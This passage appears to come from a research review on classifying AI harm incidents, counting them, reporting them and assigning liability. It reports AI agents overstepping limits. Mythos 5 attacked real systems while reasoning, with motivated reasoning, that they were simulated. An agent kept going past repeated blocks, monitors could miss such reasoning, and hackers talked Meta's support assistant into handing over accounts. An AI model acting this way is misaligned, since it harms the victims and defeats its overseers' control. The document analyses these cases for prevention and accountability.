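Four other incidents, in which Claude models got into real companies' systems, are better described as integration harm, because whoever set up the test gave the model false information about its surroundings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the test's instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic found Mythos 5's reasoning leaned towards treating its targets as simulated.

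Of the three categories, misuse fits these incidents worst. OpenAI's staff wanted health statistics and AISI's wanted a simulation hacked, so there was no malicious user to ban, as there is when criminals use an agent to attack a company's network. A filter that looked only for harmful requests would not have flagged the Medicare task. Some safeguards against misuse might still have helped, because a filter that blocks an agent's hacking attempts works whether or not a user asked for the hacking. AISI had switched such safeguards off to measure what the models could do.

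### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), by Google DeepMind's safety researchers, treats the AI system itself as a possible adversary. It covers severe risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches highly skilled people at a wide range of mental tasks. It divides these risks into four areas, mainly because each needs a different response.

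| Area | Adversary | What happens | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | A user has the system do harm that its developer does not want | Keep dangerous abilities from people who would abuse them |
| Misalignment | The AI system | The system knowingly does harm that its developer does not want | Train and oversee the model better; limit and monitor what it can do in case that fails |
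| Mistakes | Nobody | The system does harm without knowing that it will | Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing |
| Structural risks | Nobody | Many people, organisations or systems interact harmfully, and no one of them could have prevented it by behaving differently | New norms and institutions |

Misuse means much the same here as in Hoffmann's study. Harm by design has no row because the scheme is a developer's plan for preventing harm the developer does not want. Integration harm has no row of its own. The Starbucks case would probably count as a mistake rather than a structural risk, because one company could have prevented it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas overlap and leave some risks out. They were writing about far graver harm than a breached statistics portal, so their scheme was not designed for small incidents.

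Its main advantage for the two agent cases is that it splits Hoffmann's "AI failure" into mistakes, where a system does harm unknowingly, and misalignment, where it does so knowingly. Applying this distinction is difficult because it requires deciding what an agent knows.

### What Mythos 5 knew

Mythos 5's answers to direct questions suggest that it had the relevant knowledge. Its reasoning during the attacks often suggests that it did not, because it either described the maintainer as simulated or never mentioned possible harm. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs in the replays contained reasoning about harm to real people.

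Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in favor of the conclusion that lets it continue the task. They listed 15 types of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was a bot, though many human programmers keep such files. It also sometimes cited dates in 2026 as proof that its surroundings were artificial, even though the year was 2026.

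The clearly bad arguments identified all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated rather than real. Ordinary confusion would probably have produced some errors in the other direction too. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

Slanted reasoning of this kind falls between a mistake and knowing harm. In similar cases, criminal courts sometimes treat defendants who deliberately avoided learning an inconvenient fact as having known it. That rule fits a model poorly, because the slant may be a habit from training rather than a choice. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded reasoning that led to finished tasks, whether or not the reasoning was sound. They call their evidence indirect because they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model.

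On balance, the Mythos 5 case looks closer to misalignment than to a mistake. The Medicare case is harder to classify. Repeated blocks strongly suggest that a visitor is unwelcome, but an agent might treat a refused request as a technical fault to work around. An investigator would need the agent's reasoning from that run to tell how it interpreted the blocks, and even that reasoning might be as slanted as Mythos 5's.

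### What a separate category would add

Labelling an incident as misalignment would help the developer identify a repair that tends to be missed under the other labels. Correcting the facts did not stop Mythos 5, and removing its internet connection would not change how it behaves the next time it has one. The developer has to change how the model weighs obeying a limit against finishing a task, then test the result in many situations, because a model's answers about right and wrong don't reliably predict how it will act during a long job. AISI therefore treats securing the test environment and improving alignment as separate tasks.

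Investigators would also know to be wary of the agent's own records. A malfunctioning program's log is usually a fair account of what it did, but an agent's motivated reasoning can make a harmful action look legitimate to both human readers and monitoring software. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident because of such reasoning.

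Distinguishing misaligned behaviour from ordinary bugs also has a practical use. Australia plans an AI safety regulator and standards that would require companies to report "misaligned behavior" quickly, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Companies can't comply reliably unless they can tell the two apart, and a database that files both under "failure" would be little help to the regulator.

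### Responsibility without the agent's intentions

To decide who is responsible, it may be enough to know that no person intended the harm. Patrick (2026) points out in *Criminal bots. When AI goes rogue, who goes to jail?* that an AI agent has no legal personality and can't go to prison. People and companies therefore have to take the blame and pay the compensation. Similarly, if a tiger escapes from a zoo and injures someone, a court will generally hold the zoo liable without considering the tiger's intentions.

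In the Medicare case, OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user, so its responsibility doesn't depend on how the incident is classified. In the AISI case, Anthropic trained the model, while AISI set the task, opened the internet connection and switched off the safeguards. A fair division of responsibility between them would depend mainly on what each could foresee and control, and little on the model's state of mind.

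PM&C writes that incidents of this kind "were warnings months ago and are a reality now". A company whose agent breaks into a government website next year will therefore struggle to argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable, and it may well be reckless if it has ignored earlier breaches.

Existing law may still have a gap, because computer crime offences usually require a person who knew that the access was unauthorised. It is unclear whether the Medicare breach broke any Australian law. The government has accepted a recommendation to consider options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). It also plans a duty of care that would make AI companies responsible for building in safety, as GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* reports. Both approaches would focus on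 what the company did to prevent harm, so prosecutors and regulators should not have to prove what an agent knew.

A separate category could even lead people to blame companies too little. The phrase "rogue agent", which the Australian government has also used, draws attention to the software and away from the company that gave it a task and did not notice the breach for weeks. Few outsiders could apply the category well, because editors of incident databases mostly have to work from news reports. AISI and Anthropic let only a small number of their own researchers read the unredacted transcripts, though AISI is sharing transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and analyses incidents.

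These objections are convincing about responsibility but much less so about prevention, because a developer who knows that a model pursues its task past clear limits knows what to work on. An incident record can serve both purposes if it lists human intention and the agent's conduct separately. For the Medicare breach, an editor could enter "nobody" under who intended harm and note in another field that the agent carried on after repeated blocks, without having to decide whether it understood them.

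## Classifying real incidents and counting them

Separate fields for human intention and the system's conduct are useful only if different annotators fill them in the same way. Hoffmann defines six mechanisms but gives no order for considering them. The questions below turn her definitions into a procedure. An annotator should answer every question, even after a "yes", because an attack and a malfunction can contribute to the same harm.

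| Question | What a "yes" supports | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the AI system make a difference to whether the harm happened? | The event is an AI incident | The sequence of events; what people could have done without the system |
| 2. Did the developer of the finished product want the harm? | Harm by design | Adverts, instructions, training data, internal messages |
| 3. Did anyone else set out to do harm through the system? | Misuse or an attack | Messages, account history, what the person gained |
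| 4. If so, did that person get past a safeguard or exploit a flaw? | An attack (if the system did its ordinary job, misuse) | Prompts, logs, rules on what the system should refuse |
| 5. Did the system do something its developer or deployer did not intend? | AI failure | Specifications, test results, logs, later repairs |
| 6. Did a person whose job was to check the system miss its mistake or let it through? | Failure of human oversight | Review procedures, workload, authority to overrule the system |
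| 7. If the answers to questions 2 to 6 are all "no", would a change in the setting reduce the harm while the software stayed the same? | Integration harm | Comparisons with times or places without the system; staffing and working practices |

The annotator considers the developer's aim early because it affects what counts as a failure. A nudify app that returns a convincing nude is working as intended, whereas a children's drawing app that did the same would have failed badly. Integration harm comes last because the annotator has to rule out the other explanations first. When an incident involves several products, such as a website and the model it runs on, the annotator should ask questions 2 to 7 about each.

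"Unknown" should be an acceptable answer throughout. Sidhu and colleagues report that Goals, Methods, and Failures, one of the classification schemes at the AI Incident Database, marks each label as "known" or "potential", which partly allows for this. They also report that none of the database's several schemes covers all of its incidents.

### Meta's support assistant

In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that would help people "resolve account problems" and take down impostors' accounts (Tangermann, 2026, *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*). Hackers found they could ask it to add a new email address to someone else's Instagram account. They then used that address to reset the password and lock out the owner.

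*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of the harm to 17 April. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the trick became widely known on 31 May, when instructions spread on Telegram. Hackers put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, and offered other accounts for sale. Meta eventually counted 20,225 potentially compromised accounts, according to Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026).

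The hackers plainly wanted this, and nothing suggests that Meta did. The remaining questions are harder, and their answers depend on facts that are mostly in Meta's records.

| If the records showed that... | The case would look more like... |
|---|---|
| The assistant was supposed to ask for proof of ownership, and certain wording talked it out of doing so | An attack |
| Meta's rules let the assistant add an address for anyone who asked, and the hackers simply asked | Misuse |
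| Meta had built an ownership check, but a bug stopped it from working | AI failure, or an ordinary software failure |
| Staff were supposed to review changes of address and approved them without looking | Failure of human oversight |
| The assistant followed its rules, and honest users lost accounts, for example because a relative recovered the wrong one | Integration harm |

The press reports contain evidence for several of these. Krebs on Security reports that the assistant added an address as part of its standard password-reset procedure, which points to misuse. But Tangermann reports that the hackers first used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear to be in the owner's region. They would have had little reason to do this unless some check used location, and getting around a check points to an attack. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026)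 reports that Meta also confirmed email verification had failed during password resets, which is evidence of a failure. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, takeovers reportedly continued a day after Meta said it had fixed the flaw.

The incident fits best under two labels, attack and failure. The hackers exploited a weakness to get accounts Meta never meant to give them, and Meta's own verification step did not work. It is less clear that this was an *AI* failure. If the missing check belonged to the ordinary account software behind the assistant, the hackers could also have taken the accounts through a web form connected to that software.

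The hackers' intentions rule out integration harm under Hoffmann's definition. But the takeovers depended on Meta's decision to let an assistant change the address on an account, so an incident record should include that permission however the incident is classified.

Sources still disagree on some basic facts. Tech Times reports that the system skipped verification for six weeks, which matches the period from 17 April to 31 May, but Tangermann cites Telegram messages suggesting that the weakness was several months old. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) describes the victims as people without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code. But in Tangermann's account, the new email address let the hackers complete that step.

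Allmendinger and colleagues classify the case as an attack on an AI system, a type they later group with "system failures". The AI Incident Database lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta, so a researcher who searched for harmful deployers might count it as misuse. The same case could therefore be counted in three totals, but only once in each, even though it may have affected more than 20,000 accounts. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem when to count a repeated failure as one incident and when to count it as many.

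### Three counts of incidents

Researchers have counted incidents in different ways. Only Hoffmann's count, a random sample of 200 incidents, uses the six mechanisms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers only AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Its 499 incidents come from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection. Allmendinger and colleagues combined both collections with the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news reports automatically.

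| Study | Incidents | Labels for each incident | Main counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 200, involving any kind of AI | Every mechanism that contributed | AI failure in 89; harm by design or misuse, with no way to tell which, in 48 |
| Li and colleagues | 499, involving generative AI | Every "failure mode" that contributed | Problems of use in 301, including malicious use in 198 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 9,001, involving any kind of AI, from January 2016 to September 2026 | One type of risk | "Malicious actors and misuse" in 3,828, of which 1,706 name no AI developer or deployer |

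AI failure contributed to 44.5% of the 200 incidents in Hoffmann's sample. Allowing for sampling error, the share in the whole database was probably between 38% and 51%. This range doesn't account for incidents missing from the database.

The 48 incidents that could be either harm by design or misuse make up 24% of the sample. The sample therefore can't show which of the two is more common in the database unless one has over 48 more confirmed cases than the other. Hoffmann treats this as a reason to invest in better data.

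Li and colleagues found problems of use in 60% of their incidents, about one and a half times the share that involved malicious use. The problems of use include students passing off AI work as their own and lawyers filing court papers without checking them for invented cases. These students and lawyers aren't misusing AI in Hoffmann's sense, because they don't mean to hurt anyone. Problems in development contributed to 118 incidents, problems in design to 112 and problems with a product's release to nine.

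Most of the incidents harmed someone other than the user. People who were depicted in fake pornography or lost money to voice-cloning scams had not chosen to use the technology and got nothing from it. When the system harmed its user, the most common cause was "hallucination", in which a model states something false as fact.

Li and colleagues also assumed the worst case when a report did not make clear whether anyone had suffered. This could exaggerate some harms. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and they coded it as if this had been the wrong decision.

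### Why the totals differ

The range of systems explains part of the difference. A sample of generative AI leaves out driver-assistance software, facial recognition and risk scores for defendants, which supply many of Hoffmann's examples of failure. Within generative AI, Li and colleagues found that hallucination was prevalent in systems that produce text, while malicious use was the most prevalent problem for images, video and audio. They contrast their results with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI, which found that most harm was not malicious and fell on the person using the system.

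But Allmendinger and colleagues included every kind of AI and still put 43% of incidents under malicious actors and misuse, compared with 13% under the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. One reason may be that they covered a later period, when tools for making convincing fakes were cheaper and easier to find. Their sources may also have contributed, since 6,129 of their 9,001 incidents came from the OECD's monitor, which Li and colleagues deliberately left out because no person reviews its entries and it defines incidents more broadly.

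The categories also overlap less than their names suggest. Allmendinger and colleagues' "malicious actors and misuse" covers weapons and intimate deepfakes of individuals, so it includes harm by design. Li and colleagues' "malicious use" also covers fake nudes, whether from a nudify app or a general image model. Both counts are best read as counts of deliberate harm, and they can't be used to estimate how often people misuse systems that developers made for something else.

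Allowing only one label per incident also changes the result. When a lawyer cites cases that an AI invented, Li and colleagues record both hallucination and improper use. Allmendinger and colleagues choose only one type of risk, and in close calls they first ask who drove the harm. If a person deliberately used AI to hurt someone, they classify the incident under malicious actors and misuse, even if a poor safeguard also contributed. Hoffmann could record more than one mechanism in such a case.

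Allmendinger and colleagues' own study shows most clearly how much selection matters. They mainly wanted to know whether companies had warned investors about AI risks, so they kept only the 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The share of incidents under malicious actors and misuse fell from 43% to 8%, and the share under AI safety and failures rose from 13% to 30%. Someone who saw only this smaller set would think deliberate harm was a minor problem. The shares changed mainly because reports of deepfakes and scams often don't name a company. The smaller set also excludes incidents linked only to OpenAI, which was not filing with the SEC but was linked to more incidents than any SEC-filing company except Alphabet.

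None of the three studies therefore supports a statement such as "most AI harm is misuse" or "most AI harm is accidental". It is safer to compare incidents within one study, for example to see which media attract deliberate abuse, as long as reporting habits do not differ too much between the groups.

### Coding rules for purpose and misuse

Allmendinger and colleagues have published the detailed rules their coders followed, so readers can see where another coder might disagree. AI did most of the coding. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently labelled a fixed 10% sample. Each label had to come with an exact quotation from the incident record or a linked article.

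As well as the type of risk, the coder records whether the harm arose from the intended use or from misuse. It first states the system's intended purpose in one clause, preferably from something the provider has said. It then considers the use that led to the harm and chooses one of three labels:

- "Within purpose" means that people used the system for what it is evidently for, even if the harm came from an error, bias or the design itself.
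- "Misuse" means that somebody used it in a way that did not match its purpose, even if the system worked exactly as designed. The coder then records whether the deployer, a user or a third party was responsible.
- "Unclear" is only for cases in which the material does not show how anyone used the system.

The coder must not copy the purpose listed in the incident databases, because in misuse cases those entries often describe what the wrongdoer wanted. The coder also does not consider whether the provider could have foreseen the misuse, which the rules treat as a legal question.

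These labels divide incidents differently from Hoffmann's scheme. A nudify app that produces a fake nude is "within purpose", and so are the Starbucks scheduling tool and the Arkansas care algorithm, so one label covers harm by design, integration harm and AI failure. But researchers could recover much of the distinction by combining the label with the type of risk. An intimate deepfake would then be a malicious risk within the system's purpose if it came from a dedicated app, or a malicious risk through misuse if it came from a general image model. The data are public, so researchers could count these incidents now.

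The result would still depend on how coders handled unidentified tools. The rules do not let coders choose "unclear" just because a tool's purpose is unstated. If an article describes a fake nude but not the software behind it, the coder knows how somebody used the tool but is under pressure to guess what it was for. Hoffmann put such cases in a separate group, which reflects the evidence more faithfully. The 1,706 malicious incidents with no named developer or deployer suggest that the problem would be common.

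### What the agreement figures cover

Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. If two coders agree on 90% of incidents and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

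Allmendinger and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 between Claude Opus 5.5 and a human coder on 100 incidents, taking their main labels together. Over three runs, the two Claude models' agreement with each other was:

| Label | Kappa between the two models |
|---|---|
| Type of risk | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Who suffered the harm | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Where the harm arose (the system's own output, people's interaction with it, or wider society) | 0.73 to 0.80 |
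| Developer | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Deployer | 0.66 to 0.84 |

These are good results, especially for the type of risk, and they make it unlikely that careless labelling produced the 43%. The comparison with a person is more valuable, even though it involved only one, because two models from the same company may make the same mistakes. The lower figures for deployers are unsurprising because people define "deployer" so differently.

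The study gives no separate figure for the label that distinguishes intended use from misuse. That label needs its own test because coders must judge purpose, which they can get wrong even after correctly identifying the developer and the type of risk. A useful test would include plenty of borderline cases, such as face-swapping apps and general image models with weak safeguards, because a sample of mostly scams and car crashes would be too easy to classify.

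There is less evidence of agreement between annotators for the other two counts. In Li and colleagues' study, two of the researchers trained together on 10% of the incidents, coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. This probably improved the final labels, but it doesn't show how often two people who hadn't trained together would agree when using the same definitions. Hoffmann's sample has no agreement figure either, so we don't know how reliably annotators can tell integration harm from AI failure.

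### Reporting bias and slow harm

An incident reaches a public database only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to an AI system and tells a journalist or an editor. Deepfakes easily meet these conditions because the victim can see the fake, people readily understand what is wrong with it, and it makes a good story. Li and colleagues suspect that such cases are overreported, while problems that companies find during development are underreported because the companies have little reason to publish them. People who secretly use AI at work or university also have reason to keep quiet.

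Companies' SEC filings do little to fill the gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues found that, of 1,901 incidents involving companies that file with the SEC, the companies reported only 33 (1.7%) in their filings. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. Companies write these filings for investors, so they are likely to leave out harms that cost the company nothing.

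This system is especially likely to miss integration harm. A 911 caller in Chicago might wait six minutes instead of five for a dispatcher to find an officer, with no way of knowing that gunfire alerts elsewhere in the district caused the extra minute. No single call would have made a convincing news story about AI, and the delay became visible only when researchers compared years of police records. Starbucks staff, by contrast, could see that their hours kept changing and knew what was producing their rotas.

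The AIAAIC Repository's definition of an incident adds to the problem because it refers to a "sudden" event, and a gradual loss of skill among doctors has no obvious starting date. Even for harms with a known start, Allmendinger and colleagues found that the date in the database came a median of 117 days after the harm began, and more than 485 days after for a quarter of the incidents. The calculation could not include harms with no identifiable beginning, so it probably understates the delay for slow harms.

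Incident databases do sometimes record diffuse harm, as a case in Turkey shows. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, threatening their income. If Google did not intend this, it looks like integration harm. The case may have reached the databases because the outlets, unlike most people harmed by a change in an algorithm, could measure the effect and publish a story about it.

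Other industries know more about how many incidents go unreported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. No comparable estimate seems to exist for AI incidents. Without one, a small number of recorded integration harms is weak evidence that such harm is rare. Before-and-after studies like those researchers did in Chicago are a better way to look for integration harm than waiting for more news reports.

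### What an incident report would have to record

Annotators could settle many of the cases they now have to leave open if they knew four facts. The table compares these facts with the closest items in existing or proposed reporting frameworks, as Sidhu and colleagues describe them.

| Fact | What it would help decide | Closest item in a framework |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying model | Whether someone built a product for harm on top of a general model | CSET's proposal asks for "model cards" and "system cards", which document a model or system |
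| Changes made to it, and by whom | Whether someone removed safeguards or retrained the model for a harmful task | The European Commission's draft template asks for software and firmware versions |
| The purpose, as the developer and deployer each described it | Whether the use that led to harm was the intended one | The OECD's framework asks about the context of use and whether there was intentional misuse |
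| The system's permissions | Whether the system could take a harmful step without anyone's approval | The OECD's framework asks how autonomous the system was |

None of these items fully records how a system had been modified or what it was allowed to do. A version number identifies the product that failed, but it may not show that somebody had retrained the model on photographs of a particular woman. The answer to a question about autonomy might establish that Meta's assistant could act by itself, but not that it could change the address on an account. Permissions also change over time, so a useful report would give those in force on the day of the harm.

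The EU AI Act imposes the broadest legal reporting duty of the frameworks discussed here. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The Commission's draft template starts with simple questions, including "What went wrong with the system?", and leaves the root cause for a final report. This is sensible because a provider seldom understands a failure within two days.

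The reporting duty would not cover many of the incidents that are hardest to classify. An Instagram support assistant is probably not a high-risk system, and unpredictable shifts at a coffee shop would hardly count as serious harm under the Act. The EU has also postponed its main rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Reports will go to the authorities rather than the public, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, so they may not help outside researchers unless the authorities publish summaries.

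The OECD's framework includes more questions about causes. Someone reporting an incident can say whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, choose among explanations such as overreliance, human error and intentional misuse, and describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. The framework is a voluntary benchmark, so companies would have to answer its questions only if governments wrote them into law.

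American rules for AI incidents are narrower. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition covers catastrophic harm, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases of deception by a model. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, though an earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The Instagram takeovers would not qualify under either law. The figure of 20,225 accounts came from a data breach notification that Whittaker obtained, not from an AI incident report.

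CSET's proposal for mandatory reporting would cover near misses as well as harm. This would provide more information for preventing harm, but it would also create more work for companies and regulators. Sidhu and colleagues suggest treating details that are hard to establish at first, such as the number of people harmed, as optional or leaving them for a later report. The underlying model and the system's permissions can be required in the first report, because the company should be able to look them up on the first day.

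The four facts may be spread across several parties. A base developer may not know which apps use its model, an app maker may not know how its customers have set up the product, and the person harmed may know only the result. Wei and Heim therefore recommend collecting reports from several parties, as American regulators do for pesticides, where farm workers, doctors and poison control centres all contribute. They also warn against using one system both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because companies are less candid when a report could lead to a fine. A company can answer a question about permissions fairly safely, but saying when its managers first knew of the harm is riskier, so that question might have to go to a regulator with the power to demand documents.

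Reporting duties will help least with harm by design, because a nudify app operator who hides behind a shell company will not report which model the app runs on. In such cases, the missing facts would have to come from seized servers, court orders or the companies that host the files.

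## From the type of harm to the point of intervention

Better incident records help with prevention only if the kind of harm affects which measures work. Hoffmann thinks it does. She keeps harm by design and misuse apart, even though outsiders often can't tell which one they are looking at, because the right measure depends on who in the AI value chain intends the harm. Her argument has roughly three steps:

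1. Each kind of harm begins with a different party. Harm by design begins with the developer, misuse with the user, and integration harm with the deployer.
2. A measure prevents harm only if it changes what that party can do or wants to do.
3. Measures built for one kind of harm therefore leave the other kinds in place.

To prevent harm, a measure must break some link in the chain of events that leads to it, and different kinds of harm usually depend on different links. An email scanner can stop a phishing email after the hacker has sent it, without affecting the hacker's abilities or wishes, so the claim about what a measure must change is too strong. Whether a measure against misuse also prevents integration harm is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may vary from case to case.

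### Three cases and seven measures

The table lists judgements about whether each measure would have interrupted the events that led to harm in three cases. They are based on how such measures have worked so far, because nobody has rerun these cases with different measures in place.

| Measure | Nudify app | Phishing with a general chatbot | ShotSpotter in Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the system | Yes, if the authorities can enforce it | No: hackers can write emails by hand, and everyone else would lose the chatbot | Yes, but the police would lose the alerts too |
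| Refusals built into general models | Partly: the app is harder to build, but its maker can retrain an open model | Rarely: the request looks like ordinary office work | No: the software did its task |
| Monitoring and banning accounts | No: the operator wants these customers | Partly: the developer can ban attackers it recognises, often after they have sent some emails | No: nobody was abusing the system |
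| Pressure on payment firms, hosts and app stores | Partly: the operator loses income and customers, but can move | Partly: a host can take down the fake login page | No: the police were a lawful customer |
| Protection of the target | No: a girl can't stop classmates from using her photograph | Often: scanners catch many such emails | No: a 911 caller can't avoid the delay |
| Prosecution of the user | Partly: it may deter other pupils, but comes after the harm | Rarely: state-sponsored hackers are mostly out of reach | No: officers who answered alerts broke no law |
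| Impact assessment, followed by changes to staffing or procedures | No: the maker already knows what the app does | No: the developer already knows about phishing | Probably: more officers, or a lower priority for alerts, would have left more people free for 911 calls |

ShotSpotter is the best evidence for Hoffmann's argument. Five of the seven measures would not have helped someone waiting for the police, and a ban would have helped only by removing the system. A city could have followed all the usual advice on preventing the abuse of AI and still had the delays.

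The phishing case supports her less well. The hacker intends the harm, but the most dependable measure is in the victim's email system, and the measures aimed at the hacker are fairly weak. Here we can tell whom to blame from the type of harm, but it is a poor guide to where to intervene.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, suggest choosing where to intervene by how much context someone needs to recognise the harm. They divide the parties who could prevent AI harm into seven stages, from chip makers to end users. Measures at the early stages affect good and bad uses alike, because a chip maker can't sell a processor that will run medical research but not surveillance. These measures suit harms that are recognisable in any context, most clearly child sexual abuse material. Measures at the later stages suit harms that depend on how people use an output, such as phishing, where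 the model that writes the email has no access to the fake login page.

Context explains the phishing column better than intention does. But it doesn't explain the nudify app, whose operator knows how people use the product and doesn't want to stop them. To choose where to intervene, we need to ask both who knows enough to recognise the harm and who would be willing to prevent it, or could be made to.

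### The cheapest party to prevent the harm

Perhaps intention should not matter at all. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi popularized the accident-law principle that the cost of a harm should fall on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. Curl and Rozenshtein call this party the "least-cost avoider".

Suppose a medical chatbot's mistakes about doses cost patients $10 million a year. The developer could prevent most of them for $1 million, and the hospitals that use the chatbot could do so for $3 million. If patients checked every answer themselves, it would take $20 million worth of their time. We can identify the developer as the cheapest avoider without knowing whether the case is an AI failure, integration harm or something else.

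Real estimates are seldom this clear. In a similar example about medical misinformation, Curl and Rozenshtein accept that reasonable people will disagree about whether the developer, the deployer, the platform that spread it or the user could have prevented the harm most cheaply. They still find the principle a useful starting point and apply it partly according to the kind of harm. They favour holding developers and deployers liable for unpredictable failures, and suggest focusing on the user in cases of deliberate misuse. For material harmful in any context, they suggest it may be right to make everyone in the production chain liable for the whole harm.

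The kind of harm therefore still matters, because it affects how much effort prevention takes, and from whom. A comment on *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a LessWrong post, explains that a developer who changes a design to guard against mistakes does so once and saves every user from having to be constantly careful. Guarding against malice is much harder because a wrongdoer can adapt to the new design, whereas the wrongdoer could refrain with almost no effort.

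By that reasoning, a North Korean hacker is the cheapest avoider of a phishing attack, but no American court can make the hacker stop. It helps to separate who should pay from who should act. A court can hold a fraudster fully liable for a theft while a regulator requires banks to check unusual transfers. Intention is a good guide to who should pay, but cost and practicality are better guides to who should act.

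Cost can also be misleading when several companies have built and run a system. Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that the doctor, driver or loan officer closest to an injury often looks like the cheapest avoider but has little control over the risks that led to it. He would concentrate liability on the "Best Algorithmic Risk Governor", the party best placed to observe, evaluate and manage a risk across many cases. Signs that a party fits this role include control over training data, model design and monitoring, and the ability to see the risk across a whole population.

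Segal's emphasis on parties further up the chain is persuasive for the Arkansas care algorithm, because a nurse who assessed one patient could hardly have noticed that the software mishandled diabetes throughout the programme. The case is less clear for ShotSpotter. SoundThinking controlled the software, but the police had the records of delayed 911 calls and decided how many officers were on duty, so the city looks like the better place to intervene.

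Placing all the liability on one party can also weaken prevention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, points out that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will tend to do too little to prevent it. The Key Largo verdict avoided this problem by assigning a share of the liability to both Tesla and the driver.

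*Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes two practical tests for AI agents: how well each party could have prevented the harm, and whether it has the resources to put things right. If courts looked only at culpability, companies could use an agent's autonomy as an excuse and would have less reason to control it. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue would vary the rule by product. He sketches a scheme modelled on workers' compensation for some physical harms, but reaches a different conclusion for financial and legal AI, where the developer or the professional adviser may well be able to prevent bad advice at the lowest cost.

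Identifying the right party does not give it a reason to act. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to company filings. In half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk to investors beforehand and did not do so in its next filing. Only 1% led to a revision that referred to the incident. The researchers think public authorities could change this by holding companies to account for harm to outsiders, which would turn the harm into a financial risk. There is a precedent in US mining, where injuries fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings.

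### Measures that overlap and harms that are mixed

Some measures work against several kinds of harm. If Meta's support assistant had lacked permission to change the email address on an account, hackers could not have used it to take over accounts, and an honest relative could not have used it to recover the wrong account by mistake.

Complaint procedures are another example. Hoffmann recommends them for AI failures, with a person at the deploying organisation reviewing disputed decisions, because only people with enough money can rely on the courts. A good procedure would also help a barista whose hours keep changing. It would do little for the girl in a fake nude if her complaint went to the operator who profits from the image, or for a 911 caller who doesn't know that something went wrong. Measures can therefore overlap without working everywhere, so the statement that they "leave the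 other kinds in place" is better read as a warning than as a rule.

Mixed cases call for several measures because each one sometimes fails, even though blocking a single step in the chain is in principle enough to prevent the harm. If three measures each stop half of all attempts to make fake nudes, and they fail independently, only one attempt in eight gets past all three. In practice they often fail together, because someone who knows how to retrain a model probably also knows how to find a host that ignores complaints.

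The type of harm may become clear only after an incident. Hoffmann sorted incidents that had already happened, and for 48 of the 200 in her sample she still could not tell harm by design from misuse. Someone who approves a product before launch knows even less. This hardly matters for a dedicated nudify app, because its purpose is clear from its adverts. But the developer of a general image model has to plan for misuse, attacks and failures at the same time.

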